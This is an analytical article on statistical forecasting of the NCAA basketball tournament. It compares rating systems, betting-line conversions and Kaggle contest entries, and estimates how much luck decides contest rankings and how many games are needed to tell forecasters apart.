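| Sagarin ratings | 264 | 69.8% |
| RPI | 262 | 69.3% |
| Ratings from first-round betting lines | 260 | 68.8% |

LRMC ranked first, but its lead was smaller than the ranking suggests. When LRMC and the seeds picked different winners, LRMC was right 32 times and the seeds 19 times. Kvam and Sokol report a significance level of 0.05 for this difference on a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.09, and they made nine such comparisons. LRMC's leads over the Massey ratings and the point spreads were not significant. The method's regression also used data from four of the six test seasons, although those data came from conference games, not tournament games. James Madison University's *March Madness* (2023) still rated LRMC the best overall in recent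 tournaments.

The more robust finding is that the methods differ little. The Sagarin ratings, which *USA Today* published, use wins, strength of opponents, home court and margins with a correction for blowouts, according to Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), in *Issues in Sports Forecasting*. LRMC uses similar ingredients in a completely different calculation, yet the two picked different winners in only 35 of the 378 games. Every system uses the same few thousand results, which the committee's members have also seen.

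The choice of formula mattered even less. Kvam and Sokol applied six formulas to the seeds: the ratio formula, four bell-curve formulas from Schwertman's 1991 and 1996 papers, and one by Carlin. They used each to fill in the best bracket for a pool that awards one point per correct pick. Each formula got 241 games right. Boulier and Stekler's regression got 240, and always advancing the better seed got 235¼.

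Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *Predicting the Outcomes of NCAA Basketball Championship Games* (Stekler and Klein, 2012) found that a consensus of many rankings was slightly better than seeds in the early rounds and no better later on. Live Science's *For Basketball Brackets, No Edge in Picking Upsets* describes a study by Hirt and McCrea of tournaments from 1985 to 2005 and more than three million brackets. People who picked upsets did no better than if they had followed the seeds. Stoudt and colleagues report that Zimmermann, Moorthy and Shi tried several machine-learning methods on adjusted efficiencies in 2013 and concluded that accuracy could not exceed about 75%.

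Because the measures overlap so much, a model that contains several of them can give more weight to one and less to another and still make nearly the same forecasts. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to how useful a measure is. A better test is to score the forecasts with and without the measure. *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* used a similar test on whole groups of features, adding them in stages from seeds to Elo ratings and fitted strengths.

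Adding more measures can also make forecasts worse. Stoudt and colleagues gave six machine-learning methods more than a dozen team statistics and combined the results with logistic regression. Their model scored 0.377 on the previous five tournaments, which were also its training data. On the 2014 tournament it scored 0.865, far worse than the seed benchmark and worse than predicting 50% for every game. For example, it gave New Mexico a 98% chance of beating Stanford, but Stanford won by five.

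## The 2014 winner: betting lines combined with efficiency ratings

The statisticians Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews won Kaggle's first contest in 2014 by averaging two logistic regressions, one using the point spread and the other using Ken Pomeroy's adjusted efficiency ratings. Glickman (2015), which introduced a special journal issue on the contest, cited their entry as evidence that "a fairly simple model" can predict well.

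### The point-spread model

If a team is a 5.5-point favourite, a bet on it against the spread pays only if it wins by six or more; otherwise, a bet on the underdog pays. In principle the spread reflects everything known before the game, including injuries and location. Lopez says in Skidmore College's *A $15,000 prize for best NCAA basketball picks* (2015) that the pair could leave out factors such as travel because these were "already baked into the Vegas numbers".

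Lopez and Matthews collected the spread and the result of 65,043 men's games from 12 seasons and fitted a regression with a single input:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × spread

Here p is the chance that the first-named team wins. They did not publish b₀ and b₁. The normal-curve conversion in the previous section gives a 5.5-point favourite a 69% chance, and a curve fitted to 65,043 games should give a similar figure.

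The harder problem was that bookmakers set spreads only for scheduled games. When entries were due, only the 32 first-round games had spreads, leaving 2,246 possible pairs without one. Lopez and Matthews predicted the missing spreads with a linear regression on results from the 2013–14 season. They did not disclose how the regression worked because it had already served a proprietary purpose, so nobody can reproduce the winning entry exactly. Only 31 of the predicted spreads counted towards the score, but they covered every game from the second round onwards, almost half of the score.

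Kaplan and Garstka had published a cruder solution in *March Madness and the Office Pool* (2001). Bookmakers also take bets on the total number of points in a game. If the spread is x and the total is y, the favourite's expected score is (y + x)/2 and the underdog's is (y − x)/2. A 7-point favourite in a game with a total of 140 should score 73.5 points and its opponent 66.5. Kaplan and Garstka treated these figures as each team's scoring rate against any opponent, and used the difference between two teams' rates as the expected margin in a later game.

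This method goes wrong because first-round opponents differ so much in strength. Suppose the betting lines imply that a 1 seed will beat a 16 seed 85–60 and that an 8 seed will beat a 9 seed 71–70. The method makes the 1 seed a 14-point favourite over the 8 seed, largely because the 16 seed is so weak. The results in 1998 and 1999 are consistent with this sort of overconfidence. The method's probabilities implied that it would pick 45.1 and 44.6 winners out of 63, but it picked 35 and 38. Among the ten methods that Kvam and Sokol compared, the spreads for the games themselves came second, but ratings from first-round betting lines came last, which suggests that extending spreads to other games takes a decent model.

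### The efficiency model

Lopez and Matthews had 15 candidate inputs for their second regression. Seven were Pomeroy's figures for the home team: an overall rating, plus raw and adjusted versions of offensive efficiency, defensive efficiency and tempo. Seven more were the same figures for the away team, and the last showed whether the game was at a neutral site.

They fitted each version of the model to regular-season games before 1 March in the 11 seasons from 2002–03 to 2012–13, then scored it on all games after that date. They included games outside the NCAA tournament because tournament games make up only about 1% of a season. The table shows most of the versions they reported. The numbers of terms are counted from the formulas and exclude the constant. An interaction is a product of inputs, which lets the effect of one depend on the value of another.

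| Inputs | Terms | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall rating | 1 | 0.509 |
| Difference in overall rating, site | 2 | 0.496 |
| Raw efficiencies, site | 5 | 0.538 |
| Adjusted efficiencies, site (the version they chose) | 5 | 0.487 |
| Differences in adjusted efficiencies, site | 3 | 0.487 |
| Adjusted efficiencies, overall ratings, site | 7 | 0.487 |
| Adjusted efficiencies and site, with two-way interactions | 15 | 0.488 |
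| Adjusted efficiencies, overall ratings, adjusted tempo and site, with two-way interactions | 45 | 0.488 |
| The same, with three-way interactions as well | 129 | 0.493 |

Correcting the efficiencies for opponents' strength improved the log loss by 0.051 without adding any terms to the model. Adding the neutral-site indicator to the overall rating improved it by 0.013. Making the model more complicated didn't help, and the version with 129 terms did worse than the one with three. Lopez told Skidmore College that "using the right data was much more important" than using more sophisticated models.

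The table supports that conclusion for this kind of model. But the more complex versions only added products of the same few inputs to a logistic regression. Lopez and Matthews did not report trying decision trees or neural networks, and they did not test whether a more flexible model could make better use of richer data.

The scores also overstate the model's accuracy because the efficiency figures contain leakage. For past years, Pomeroy's site gave only end-of-season figures, which he had calculated after the tournament, so the model predicted March games using ratings that already reflected their results. Lopez and Matthews acknowledged this but expected the effect to be minimal, since a season has many more regular-season games than tournament games. They also cited Kvam and Sokol's finding that games after mid-February add little to a forecast.

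That defence is weaker than it looks, because a champion's six tournament wins are about a sixth of its season and Pomeroy gives recent games more weight. Kvam and Sokol showed that late games reveal little about future games, but the problem here is that the ratings include the results of the games they are used to predict. The versions probably still rank in the same order, because all of them used figures with the same flaw. For the 2014 forecasts, Lopez and Matthews took the ratings just before the tournament, so they didn't include its results. But the regression's weights had been fitted to earlier ratings that matched past results unusually well, which would tend to make its forecasts somewhat overconfident.

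### Combining the two models

Lopez and Matthews combined the models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. They tried different weights on the tournaments from 2008 to 2013 and got the best log loss with 69% on the efficiency model and 31% on the spread model. The leakage favoured the efficiency model in this comparison, because bookmakers set each spread before the game and the ratings dated from after it. Each team could submit two entries, so they hedged by putting 75% of the weight on the efficiency model in one and 75% on the spread model in the other.

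The entry that gave more weight to efficiency ratings won with a log loss of 0.52951. The other scored 0.54107, which would have placed fourth. Over 63 games, the difference totals 0.73, about as much as a forecaster adds to their total log loss by giving the winner of one game a 30% chance instead of 62%. One tournament isn't enough to show which weighting was better, and Lopez and Matthews' simulations suggested that even an entry with the true probabilities would usually not have won.

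Under log loss, the average of two forecasts never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses, and it has a lower loss whenever the forecasts disagree. This is because log loss is a convex function of the forecast probability. Suppose one model gives the eventual winner of a game a 90% chance and the other gives it 50%. Their losses are 0.105 and 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged forecast is 70%, and its loss is 0.357.

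The same property limits how well each model could have done alone, which Lopez and Matthews did not report. As the weight on efficiency rises from 0 to 100%, the log loss follows a curve that bends upwards, so outside the two known points it can't fall below the straight line through them. That line passes through 0.541 at 25% and 0.530 at 75%, and extending it gives 0.547 at 0% and 0.524 at 100%. The spread model alone would therefore have scored 0.547 or worse and would not have won. The efficiency model alone would have scored 0.524 or worse, so this doesn't show whether the spreads helped the winning entry.

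The two models also disagreed more than the two entries did. The entries had a correlation of 0.94, and 78% of their forecasts were within 10 percentage points of each other. But each entry combined both models, so the gap between the entries was exactly half the gap between the models. For the other 22% of pairs, the spread model and the efficiency model must have differed by more than 20 points. Most of these pairs never had a real betting line, so the disagreement may reflect the predicted spreads more than the market.

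### Six methods and 329 games

The 2014 entry by Stoudt and colleagues used more elaborate methods than the winners did, and much less data. Their six methods were a support vector machine, a naive Bayes classifier, a nearest-neighbour method, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. They trained on 329 past tournament games, about one two-hundredth of the number used for the winners' spread model. They left out regular-season games, reasoning that home advantage makes them different. Lopez and Matthews handled that problem with the neutral-site indicator.

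Kaggle ran the 2014 contest in two stages. The first scored forecasts for the previous five tournaments, whose results were already public, and the second scored forecasts for the 2014 tournament. Stoudt and colleagues finished in the top 25 in the first stage but 216th in the second. Their paper gives their 2014 log loss as 0.865, the value cited earlier, in one place and 0.854 in another.

Most of the trouble came from the decision tree. The regression that combined the methods gave it a weight of 5.91, while no other method got more than 1.40. Raising the tree's forecast from 20% to 80% multiplied the odds in the final forecast by 35. The neural network's weight was negative (−1.24), so a higher forecast from it lowered the final probability. The six forecasts for Dayton against Ohio State ranged from 13% to 71% and averaged 42%, but the combined forecast was 73%. Although Dayton won,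 by one point, a combination that can exceed every individual forecast has lost the main advantage of averaging, which is that it moderates extreme forecasts.

The tree had about 20 end points, or leaves, each with about 16 training games on average. If teams like the one in question had won all 16, the tree forecast a 100% chance of winning. Stoudt and colleagues later tried two standard corrections, which pull a leaf's forecast towards 50%. For a leaf with 16 wins in 16 games, the milder one gives (16 + 1)/(16 + 2), or 94%, and the stronger one gives (16 + 10)/(16 + 20), or 72%. Corrections of this kind would have improved their score from 0.854 to 0.596, about four-fifths of the way to the winning score, although they found the fix after seeing the results. Even then, the six methods together would barely have beaten the seed benchmark and would have done worse than the median entry, which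 scored 0.566.

Stoudt and colleagues also compared their forecasts with the winners' game by game.

| Which entry picked the winner | Games | Six-method log loss | Winning entry's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 38 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 10 | 2.32 | 1.12 |
| Only Lopez and Matthews | 14 | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| Only Stoudt and colleagues | 6 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

The counts add up to 68, but the tournament has only 67 games including the preliminaries, so at least one count is slightly off. The pattern is still clear. The six-method entry scored better when both entries were right, because it was more confident, but its loss was twice as large when both were wrong. It also picked fewer winners, so it was worse at discrimination as well as calibration.

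Bad luck is a poor explanation for Stoudt and colleagues' score. They simulated 1,000 tournaments assuming their own probabilities were correct, and their actual score was far worse than nearly all the simulated ones. When they did the same with the winners' probabilities, the winning score fell in the middle of the range. The seed benchmark's score was also plausible under its own probabilities. The test can therefore reject very bad probabilities, but it can't distinguish the winning entry from a formula that uses only seeds.

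### Turning a betting line into a probability

Lopez and Matthews let past games determine how a spread translates into a probability. The alternative is the normal-curve conversion from the previous section, which as a formula is

P(favourite wins) = Φ(spread / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of actual margins around the spread, and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Bradley Carlin, a biostatistician who pioneered this approach in the 1990s, used a σ of 10 in 1996 and 11 in a later paper with Breiter. He told the Minnesota Daily (2015) that the figure was 11 or 12. In games from 2004 to 2018, σ was a little above 10 and rose somewhat for larger spreads, according to the blog Dr. Green and White (2019).

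Kaplan and Garstka derived σ from the betting line instead. They assumed each team scores at random at a steady rate, which makes σ the square root of the expected total score. A 7-point favourite then has a 74% chance of winning a game with an expected total of 120 and a 70% chance in one with an expected total of 170. The same assumption, applied to Sagarin's ratings, gave a σ near 13 for most games in the 1999 tournament.

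| Spread | σ = 10 | σ = 11 | σ = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| 7 points | 76% | 74% | 70% |
| 13 points | 90% | 88% | 84% |
| 20 points | 98% | 97% | 94% |

The choice matters most for moderately strong favourites. An earlier post by Dr. Green and White (2018) gives a 7-point favourite a 75% chance of winning, a 13-point favourite just over 90%, and a 23.5-point favourite 99%. These figures match a σ of about 10.

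Bookmakers also offer money lines, which are bets on who wins regardless of the margin. Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar (2016), in *The Conversion of Money Lines into Win Probabilities*, give the example of −160 for the favourite and +145 for the underdog. A bettor risks $160 to win $100 on the favourite, or $100 to win $145 on the underdog. To break even, a bet on the favourite must win 61.5% of the time (160/260) and a bet on the underdog 40.8% (100/245). These add up to 102.4%, and the excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin.

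The margin can be removed in different ways to make the probabilities add up to 100%. The usual method divides both figures by their sum, which gives the favourite 60.1%. Another subtracts half of the margin from each figure, which gives 60.4%. Berkowitz and colleagues show that in a game with two possible results, this second method is equivalent to a much more elaborate one by the economist Hyun Song Shin, who assumed that bookmakers set odds to protect themselves against bettors with inside information. The seven methods they reviewed reduce to these two formulas and a third, which they advise against using.

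The choice of method matters more for heavy favourites, but the difference is still small. For a line of −1150 and +890, dividing by the sum gives the favourite a 90.1% chance, and subtracting half the margin gives 90.9%. If the higher figure is right, using the lower one raises the expected log loss for that game by about 0.0004, which is much smaller than the gaps between contest entries.

### Biases in the market

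The choice of method matters because betting odds tend to understate the chances of favourites and overstate those of longshots, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. Researchers first found it in horse racing in the 1940s. Berkowitz and colleagues found it in the money lines for nearly 28,000 college basketball games from 2006–07 to 2012–13. Shin's method reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

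Studies of point spreads have found a bias in the opposite direction. Paul and Weinbach reported in 2005 that bets on heavy underdogs against the spread could have been profitable between 1996–97 and 2003–04, which means that the largest spreads were too large. Both findings can be true, because a 20-point favourite might win by only 18 on average and still win the game more often than its money line implies. The bias in spreads may also have disappeared. In the later games that Dr. Green and White examined, teams won on average by about as many points as the spread predicted.

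The comparison is cleaner in soccer, where bookmakers offer two kinds of odds on the same matches. In *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, Hegarty and Whelan found a strong favourite-longshot bias in ordinary odds on a win, a draw or a loss. The Asian handicap market, which works much like a point spread, gave efficient forecasts for the same matches. If basketball is similar, point spreads were a better choice for Lopez and Matthews than odds on which team would win.

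These biases are too small to matter much to a contest entrant. A half-point error in the spread of an evenly matched game moves the win probability by less than two percentage points and adds less than 0.001 to the expected log loss. A market can have small errors that nobody can exploit, because a bettor against the spread typically risks $110 to win $100 and so has to win 52.4% of bets to break even.

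### Markets against models

Carlin's 1996 paper, *Improved NCAA Basketball Tournament Modeling via Point Spread and Team Strength Information*, was the main precedent for the winning entry. To improve on probabilities based only on seeds, Carlin used first-round point spreads where they existed and team strength ratings for later games. On the 1994 tournament, this combination had a better log loss than regressions on seeds or computer ratings alone. The test covered only the first four rounds of one tournament, at most 60 games, so it gives little evidence of the size of the advantage. Lopez and Matthews replaced Carlin's ratings, which used final scores, with ratings per possession.

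Larger comparisons have not found a clear gap between markets and good models. Kvam and Sokol's ratings had a small lead over the point spreads, well within chance. The spreads had an advantage because bookmakers set the lines for later rounds after seeing the earlier ones. Kaplan and Garstka filled in brackets for the NCAA tournament and the second-tier National Invitation Tournament in both 1998 and 1999. Their betting-line method got 110 of 188 games right, compared with 111 for a model of regular-season results, 108 for Sagarin's ratings and 106 for the seeds. These comparisons count correct picks but don't score the probabilities.

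Prediction markets are a newer source of prices. Traders buy and sell contracts that might pay $1 if a team wins, so a price of 62 cents implies a chance of about 62%. There seems to be no published game-by-game comparison of these markets with statistical models for the 2025 or 2026 tournament. A fair comparison would have to use prices from before the first round, because by the time two teams meet in the fourth round, traders have seen each of them win three more games, while a Kaggle entrant's forecast for that game is more than a week old.

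The closest recent evidence comes from *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Goto, Takeishi and Yairi, 2026), which proposes another way to remove the bookmaker's margin from betting odds. The method subtracts the same number of standard errors from each outcome's inverse odds so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1. On 90,014 soccer matches, it beat existing odds-only methods for most of the five bookmakers. Goto has also used it in six editions of an annual basketball forecasting contest. According to the paper, entrants have credited the method's software in more than 100 medal-winning contest solutions. The software's own PyPI page, *Gambling Odds To Outcome probabilities Conversion (goto_conversion)*, lists among them the solutions that placed third and fourth out of 821 in Kaggle's 2024 basketball contest.

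These results suggest that betting odds remain a strong starting point, but they are weak evidence that the conversion method matters. A free tool that many entrants use will appear in many medal-winning entries even if it gives no advantage, and the medal count doesn't show how many of its users finished in the bottom half. The American money lines above also show that the choice of formula makes little difference when a game has only two possible results.

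### Does a contest with betting lines test modelling?

An entrant can get good forecasts for 32 of the 63 men's games by copying the first-round betting lines, without building a model. A high finish therefore doesn't show that the entrant has found a better way to measure teams. The contest rewards good probabilities whatever their source, and in 2014 anyone could look up the winners' two main sources, the spreads and Pomeroy's ratings.

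The other 31 games test an entrant's modelling, because bookmakers have not priced them when entries are due. Kaplan and Garstka's overconfident method shows how easily an entrant can go wrong on these games, and Lopez and Matthews addressed the problem with a regression that they kept private. The 2014 results also suggest that betting lines alone do not explain their win, since their spread model could not have won on its own.

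Good sources are also not enough to win. Arfa and Femiano (2015), in *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, used Pomeroy's figures and first-round betting odds the year after Lopez and Matthews won with similar data. They scored 0.480, slightly better than the median of 0.489 and far behind the winner's 0.439. Entrants who use the same odds have nearly the same forecasts for half the games, so the ranking among them depends mostly on the other half, and chance plays a larger part. One of Arfa and Femiano's lessons was to "gamble more" by adjusting a few forecasts by hand, which they said most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done.

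Comparing a model's score with that of the market's probabilities would show how much the model adds, provided both sets of forecasts cover the same games and were made at the same time. Kaggle's 2014 benchmarks used seeds, the Rating Percentage Index and point margins, but not betting lines, so an entrant could beat all of them and still do worse than someone who copied the spreads.

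## One team's results from 2021 to 2026 and the part played by luck

Jim Pleuss and Dusty Turner, who compete on Kaggle as "Beat Navy", came second out of 707 in 2021. They entered almost the same model in the next two years and finished 430th and 737th. Because they published the bad results as well as the good, their record gives some idea of how much a single high finish proves.

Their model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Its inputs included seeds, efficiency figures, conference records and five published rankings. The table is based on Pleuss and Turner's history.

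| Year | Model | What counted | Score | Place | Share of field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Random forest, tuned on correct picks | Log loss, men | 0.55585 | 2nd of 707 | Top 0.3% |
| 2022 | The same, with minor changes to inputs | Log loss, men | 0.65263 | 430th of 930 | Top 46.2% |
| 2023 | The same | Brier score, men and women | 0.22203 | 737th of 1,033 | Top 71.3% |
| 2024 | Random forest, tuned on the Brier score, with new inputs | Custom score for brackets | 0.05779 | 26th of 821 | Top 3.2% |
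| 2025 | No entry | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 | XGBoost | Brier score, men and women | – | Not published | – |

The team skipped 2025 to finish their doctorates and rebuilt the model for 2026. Their history still lists the 2026 placing as "TBD", and they don't appear to have published a final one.

### The model, the metric and the tournaments

The model barely changed between 2021 and 2023, so a worse model can't explain the team's fall in the placings. The field grew by almost half, so rivals may have improved, but the placings alone don't show whether they did.

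Pleuss and Turner attribute the 2022 result to a "chaotic tournament with many upsets". That explains the score better than the rank, because every entrant faced the same upsets, and upsets change the ranking only where entrants gave the teams different chances. Beat Navy finished just above the middle of the field with 0.653, in a contest where saying 50% every time scores 0.693. The same model came second in 2021, when there were also many upsets. According to PoolGenius' *2021 Bracket Picks Year in Review*, two 11 seeds, a 12, two 13s, a 14 and a 15 won in the first round that year.

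In 2023 Kaggle switched to the Brier score, and Pleuss and Turner note that they didn't recalibrate their model for it. This is a weak explanation for finishing 737th, because the old and new scores are both proper, so a model with good probabilities for one has good probabilities for the other. A likelier weakness is that they had tuned the original model on how many winners it picked instead of on its probabilities. The contest had also changed to make women's games half of the score.

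For 2024 they tuned the model on the Brier score and sorted teams into five styles of play, on the theory that some styles do well against others. They jumped to 26th, but Kaggle asked for brackets that year, so the result is weak evidence that these changes improved the model's probabilities. Favourites also did better than in 2023. PoolGenius' *2024 Bracket Picks Year in Review* (2024) describes 2023 as relatively heavy on upsets, with no team seeded better than 4 in the last four, while two 1 seeds met in the 2024 final. Beat Navy had picked one of them, Purdue, as champion, but it lost to Connecticut.

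### Why scores from different years don't compare

Beat Navy's score of 0.556 in 2021 was the second best of 707, but in 2015 it would have been much worse than the median entry's 0.489. CLIST lists another entrant who came 44th in 2015 with a log loss of 0.47 and 33rd in 2016 with a worse log loss of 0.54.

Some of the difference between years can be estimated before the first game. Decary and colleagues used pre-tournament probabilities from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight to calculate the expected score, out of 192, of the better of two well-chosen brackets. Their best method gave about 112 points for 2021, 105 for 2022 and 99 for 2023. Bracket points depend heavily on the champion, so these figures are only a rough guide to how predictable all 63 games were, but they suggest that the men's tournament got harder to forecast in each of the years when Beat Navy's results got worse.

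The rest of the difference comes from the game results. In 2023, the 16 seed Fairleigh Dickinson beat Purdue, a 1 seed. Paine notes in *Who Knew Best In NCAA Tournament Round 1?* that Ken Pomeroy's ratings had Purdue 7th in the country and Fairleigh Dickinson 312th. An entrant who gave Purdue a 98% chance got a Brier score of 0.96 for that game, which added 0.0076 to the average over 126 games. For an entrant who said 90%, the game added only 0.0012 less. The upset therefore worsened 2023 scores across the field but changed the rankings little.

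Beat Navy's scores of 0.653 in 2022 and 0.222 in 2023 can't be compared directly because the metric changed. Measuring each against a forecast of 50% for every game doesn't make them comparable either. The team's score was 6% better than that baseline in 2022 and 11% better in 2023, but its rank fell by 307 places. One reason may be that the women's games are usually easier to forecast. The 2024 competition used a custom metric, so the team's 0.058 that year is less impressive than it would be as an ordinary Brier score. Under that metric, CLIST lists an entrant in 242nd place with 0.07.

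Ranks avoid these problems but depend on who else enters, and the 2026 field was about five times as large as 2021's. The distance from the same year's median is probably the best simple measure, provided the format is the same.

### The 2014 contest, replayed 10,000 times

Lopez and Matthews, the 2014 winners, wanted to know how much of their own success was luck. Kaggle gave them all the entries, which they count as 433. They assumed a set of "true" probabilities, used it to draw a winner for each game at random until one team was left, and then scored and ranked all 433 entries on the results. They did this 10,000 times for each of five assumptions about the truth:

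- their winning entry, which gave 75% of the weight to efficiency ratings
- their other entry, which gave 75% of the weight to point spreads
- the median forecast of the top ten entries for each pairing
- the median forecast of all the entries
- 50% for every game

The ranges in the table cover 95% of the simulated tournaments.

| Assumed truth | Winning entry: median rank (range) | First | Top ten | Other entry: median rank (range) | First | Top ten |
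|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 14 (1–164) | 11.65% | 44.47% | 59 (1–202) | 3.90% | 17.69% |
| Other entry | 53 (2–205) | 2.22% | 20.72% | 11 (1–168) | 15.57% | 48.79% |
| Median of top ten | 92 (2–245) | 1.89% | 11.96% | 99 (2–236) | 2.02% | 8.85% |
| Median of all entries | 146 (5–266) | 0.63% | 4.77% | 145 (4–261) | 0.88% | 5.04% |
| 50% every time | 226 (135–285) | 0% | under 0.01% | 264 (186–299) | 0% | 0% |

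Even with the exact true probabilities, one entry won only 12% of the time and the other 16%, and each missed the top ten more often than not. If the winner were drawn at random, each entry would have a 0.23% chance, so knowing the true probabilities multiplied the first entry's chance of winning by about 50 and the second's by about 67.

Those are upper limits, because nobody's forecasts are exactly right. The medians are more realistic estimates of the true probabilities, since they average out some of the entrants' mistakes. If the median of the top ten was right, the winning entry had a 1.9% chance of coming first. If the median of all entries was right, it had a 0.6% chance, about three times that of a random entry. Lopez and Matthews gave a range of five to fifty times the chance of a random entry.

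Many other entries could have won. In simulations that treated the winning entry's probabilities as correct, 336 of the 433 entries came first in at least one tournament. The other 97 had little or no chance, so bad forecasts did reliably lose.

The actual winning score, 0.52951, was worse than most of the winning scores in the simulations. Lopez and Matthews suggest that this was because Connecticut won the title as a 7 seed. Only four champions since 1979 had been seeded worse than 3, and most models made Connecticut the underdog in several of its games.

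We can use these ranges to judge Beat Navy's record roughly. If the median forecasts of the top ten are treated as the true probabilities, the winning 2014 forecasts could have finished anywhere from 2nd to 245th of 433, or from the top 0.5% to the top 57%. Beat Navy's 2021 finish, in the top 0.3%, was slightly better than this range, so by this standard the team was unusually lucky that year. Its 2022 finish, in the top 46%, was well within the range, so the fall from 2021 doesn't require any loss of skill. Its 2023 finish, in the top 71%, was well below the range, which suggests a real weakness, perhaps in the women's forecasts, though the 2014 ranges come from a smaller contest with only men's games.

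### How a less accurate forecaster wins

An entry that gives the true probabilities can lose because some of its hundreds of rivals make errors that happen to improve their scores. For example, if a favourite with a 75% chance of winning does win, an entrant who predicted 85% scores better than one who predicted 75%.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses a model contest to show how much luck can affect results. The contest has 100 questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%. Each contestant has a fixed error and misses the true probability by that amount on every question, up or down at random. In one-on-one comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually wins. A contestant with an error of 10 percentage points beats one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time.

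With 300 contestants whose errors range from 0 to 30 points, the winner is most often around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never win. Their forecasts are nearly identical, so their scores are too. The larger group behind them makes more varied forecasts, and a few of them get lucky and score higher.

Aldous gives a simpler case with 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%. The score is the sum of the squared errors, so a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Among 300 contestants of mixed ability, Aldous expects a winning score of around 23.

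The paradox depends on some contestants being very accurate. When Aldous raised the smallest error from zero to 15 points, the better forecasters won more often than the worse ones, though less reliably than one might expect. The paradox also depends on the contestants' errors being independent. Aldous acknowledges that real contestants look at the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them can get lucky in different ways. This probably helps to explain why an entry with the exact true probabilities did fairly well against the real 2014 entries but would never have won in Aldous's first simulation.

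Other Kaggle entrants' results are consistent with luck playing a large role. *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* reports that the model published by the 2019 winner would have come 88th of 441 in 2017 and 349th of 934 in 2018. Those are respectable results, but they wouldn't have made the model stand out. The entrant behind *predicting march madness*, a code repository, finished in the top 10% in 2016 with a simple method, then refined it and finished in the top 25% in 2017. LaRock spent a few years in the middle of the pack before coming 21st in 2026, and credits the improvement to trusting the model over basketball intuition. That may be right, but one good year is too little evidence to confirm it.

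### How many games it takes to rank two forecasters

Suppose that the favourite has a true 75% chance in every game and a forecaster says exactly that. The log loss is 0.288 when the favourite wins and 1.386 when it loses, for an average of 0.562. The standard deviation for a single game, and the standard error of the average over 63 games, are

standard deviation = (1.386 − 0.288) × √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.476

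standard error = 0.476 / √63 = 0.060

So even a perfect forecaster would score between about 0.44 and 0.68 in 95% of tournaments. Beat Navy's log loss rose by 0.097 from 2021 to 2022. The difference between scores from two independent years has a standard error of 0.085, so a rise of 0.097 would be unremarkable even if the model and the difficulty of the games had stayed the same.

Now add a rival who says 70% in every game. Both forecasters see the same results, so what matters is the difference between their scores in each game. When the favourite wins, the better forecaster gains ln(0.75/0.70) = 0.069 on the rival. When it loses, the better forecaster gives back ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.182. The average gain is

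0.75 × 0.069 − 0.25 × 0.182 = 0.0062 per game

The standard deviation of this difference is 0.109 per game, so the standard error of its average over 63 games is 0.014, more than twice the average gain. The worse forecaster gets the better score if fewer than 46 of the 63 favourites win, which happens in about 30% of tournaments.

For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, the number of games has to be

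N = (2 × 0.1088 / 0.00616)² ≈ 1,250

That is about 20 men's tournaments, and Kaggle has held only 12 contests. Even 20 tournaments would often be inconclusive, because the observed gap would exceed two standard errors only half of the time. Raising that to 80% of the time would take about 2,500 games, or 40 tournaments.

### What the calculation assumes

If the favorite had a 75% chance of winning every game, a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Real games vary, but the assumption is reasonable on average. Beat Navy's best men's model scored 0.1871 on past tournaments.

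The size of the gap between the forecasters matters much more. The Brier score gives a convenient formula. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by d, the average gap per game is d² and its standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). Setting the gap equal to two standard errors gives

N = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

| Rival's error | Games needed | Men's tournaments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7,500 | 119 |
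| 5 points | 1,200 | 19 |
| 10 points | 300 | 5 |

A contest can therefore identify a poor forecaster within a few years, but it can't distinguish between good ones. Telling forecasters apart takes almost the same number of games with the Brier score as with log loss, so Kaggle's change of metric barely affected how reliable the ranking is for games like these.

The table is also optimistic because it assumes that one forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 8 percentage points and the other by 10, and their errors are unrelated. The expected gap in their Brier scores is 0.10² − 0.08² = 0.0036 per game, but their forecasts differ by about 13 points, so the actual gap varies widely from game to game. The expected gap would reach two standard errors only after about 3,800 games, or 60 tournaments.

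Finally, the calculation treats games as independent, but a forecaster who underrates a team makes the same mistake each time that team plays. For an entrant who had underrated Connecticut in 2014, the team's six wins were closer to one piece of bad luck than to six separate ones. The effective number of games is therefore smaller than 63.

### Pairing, pooling and extra games

Scoring forecasters on the same games greatly reduces the number of games needed to compare them. If the 75% forecaster and the 70% forecaster were scored on different games, luck would affect each score separately. The standard deviation of the difference would be 0.60 per game instead of 0.109, and the comparison would need about 38,000 games for each forecaster, or 600 tournaments.

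Two entrants on the same leaderboard forecast the same games, which reduces the noise in the gap between their scores, but estimating the remaining uncertainty requires their game-by-game forecasts. In 2022, one entrant on CLIST came 136th with a log loss of 0.62, about 0.03 better than Beat Navy. If two entrants' forecasts differ by ten percentage points in a typical game, the standard error of the gap between their scores is also about 0.03. The score gap that put these two entrants almost 300 places apart could therefore be one standard error.

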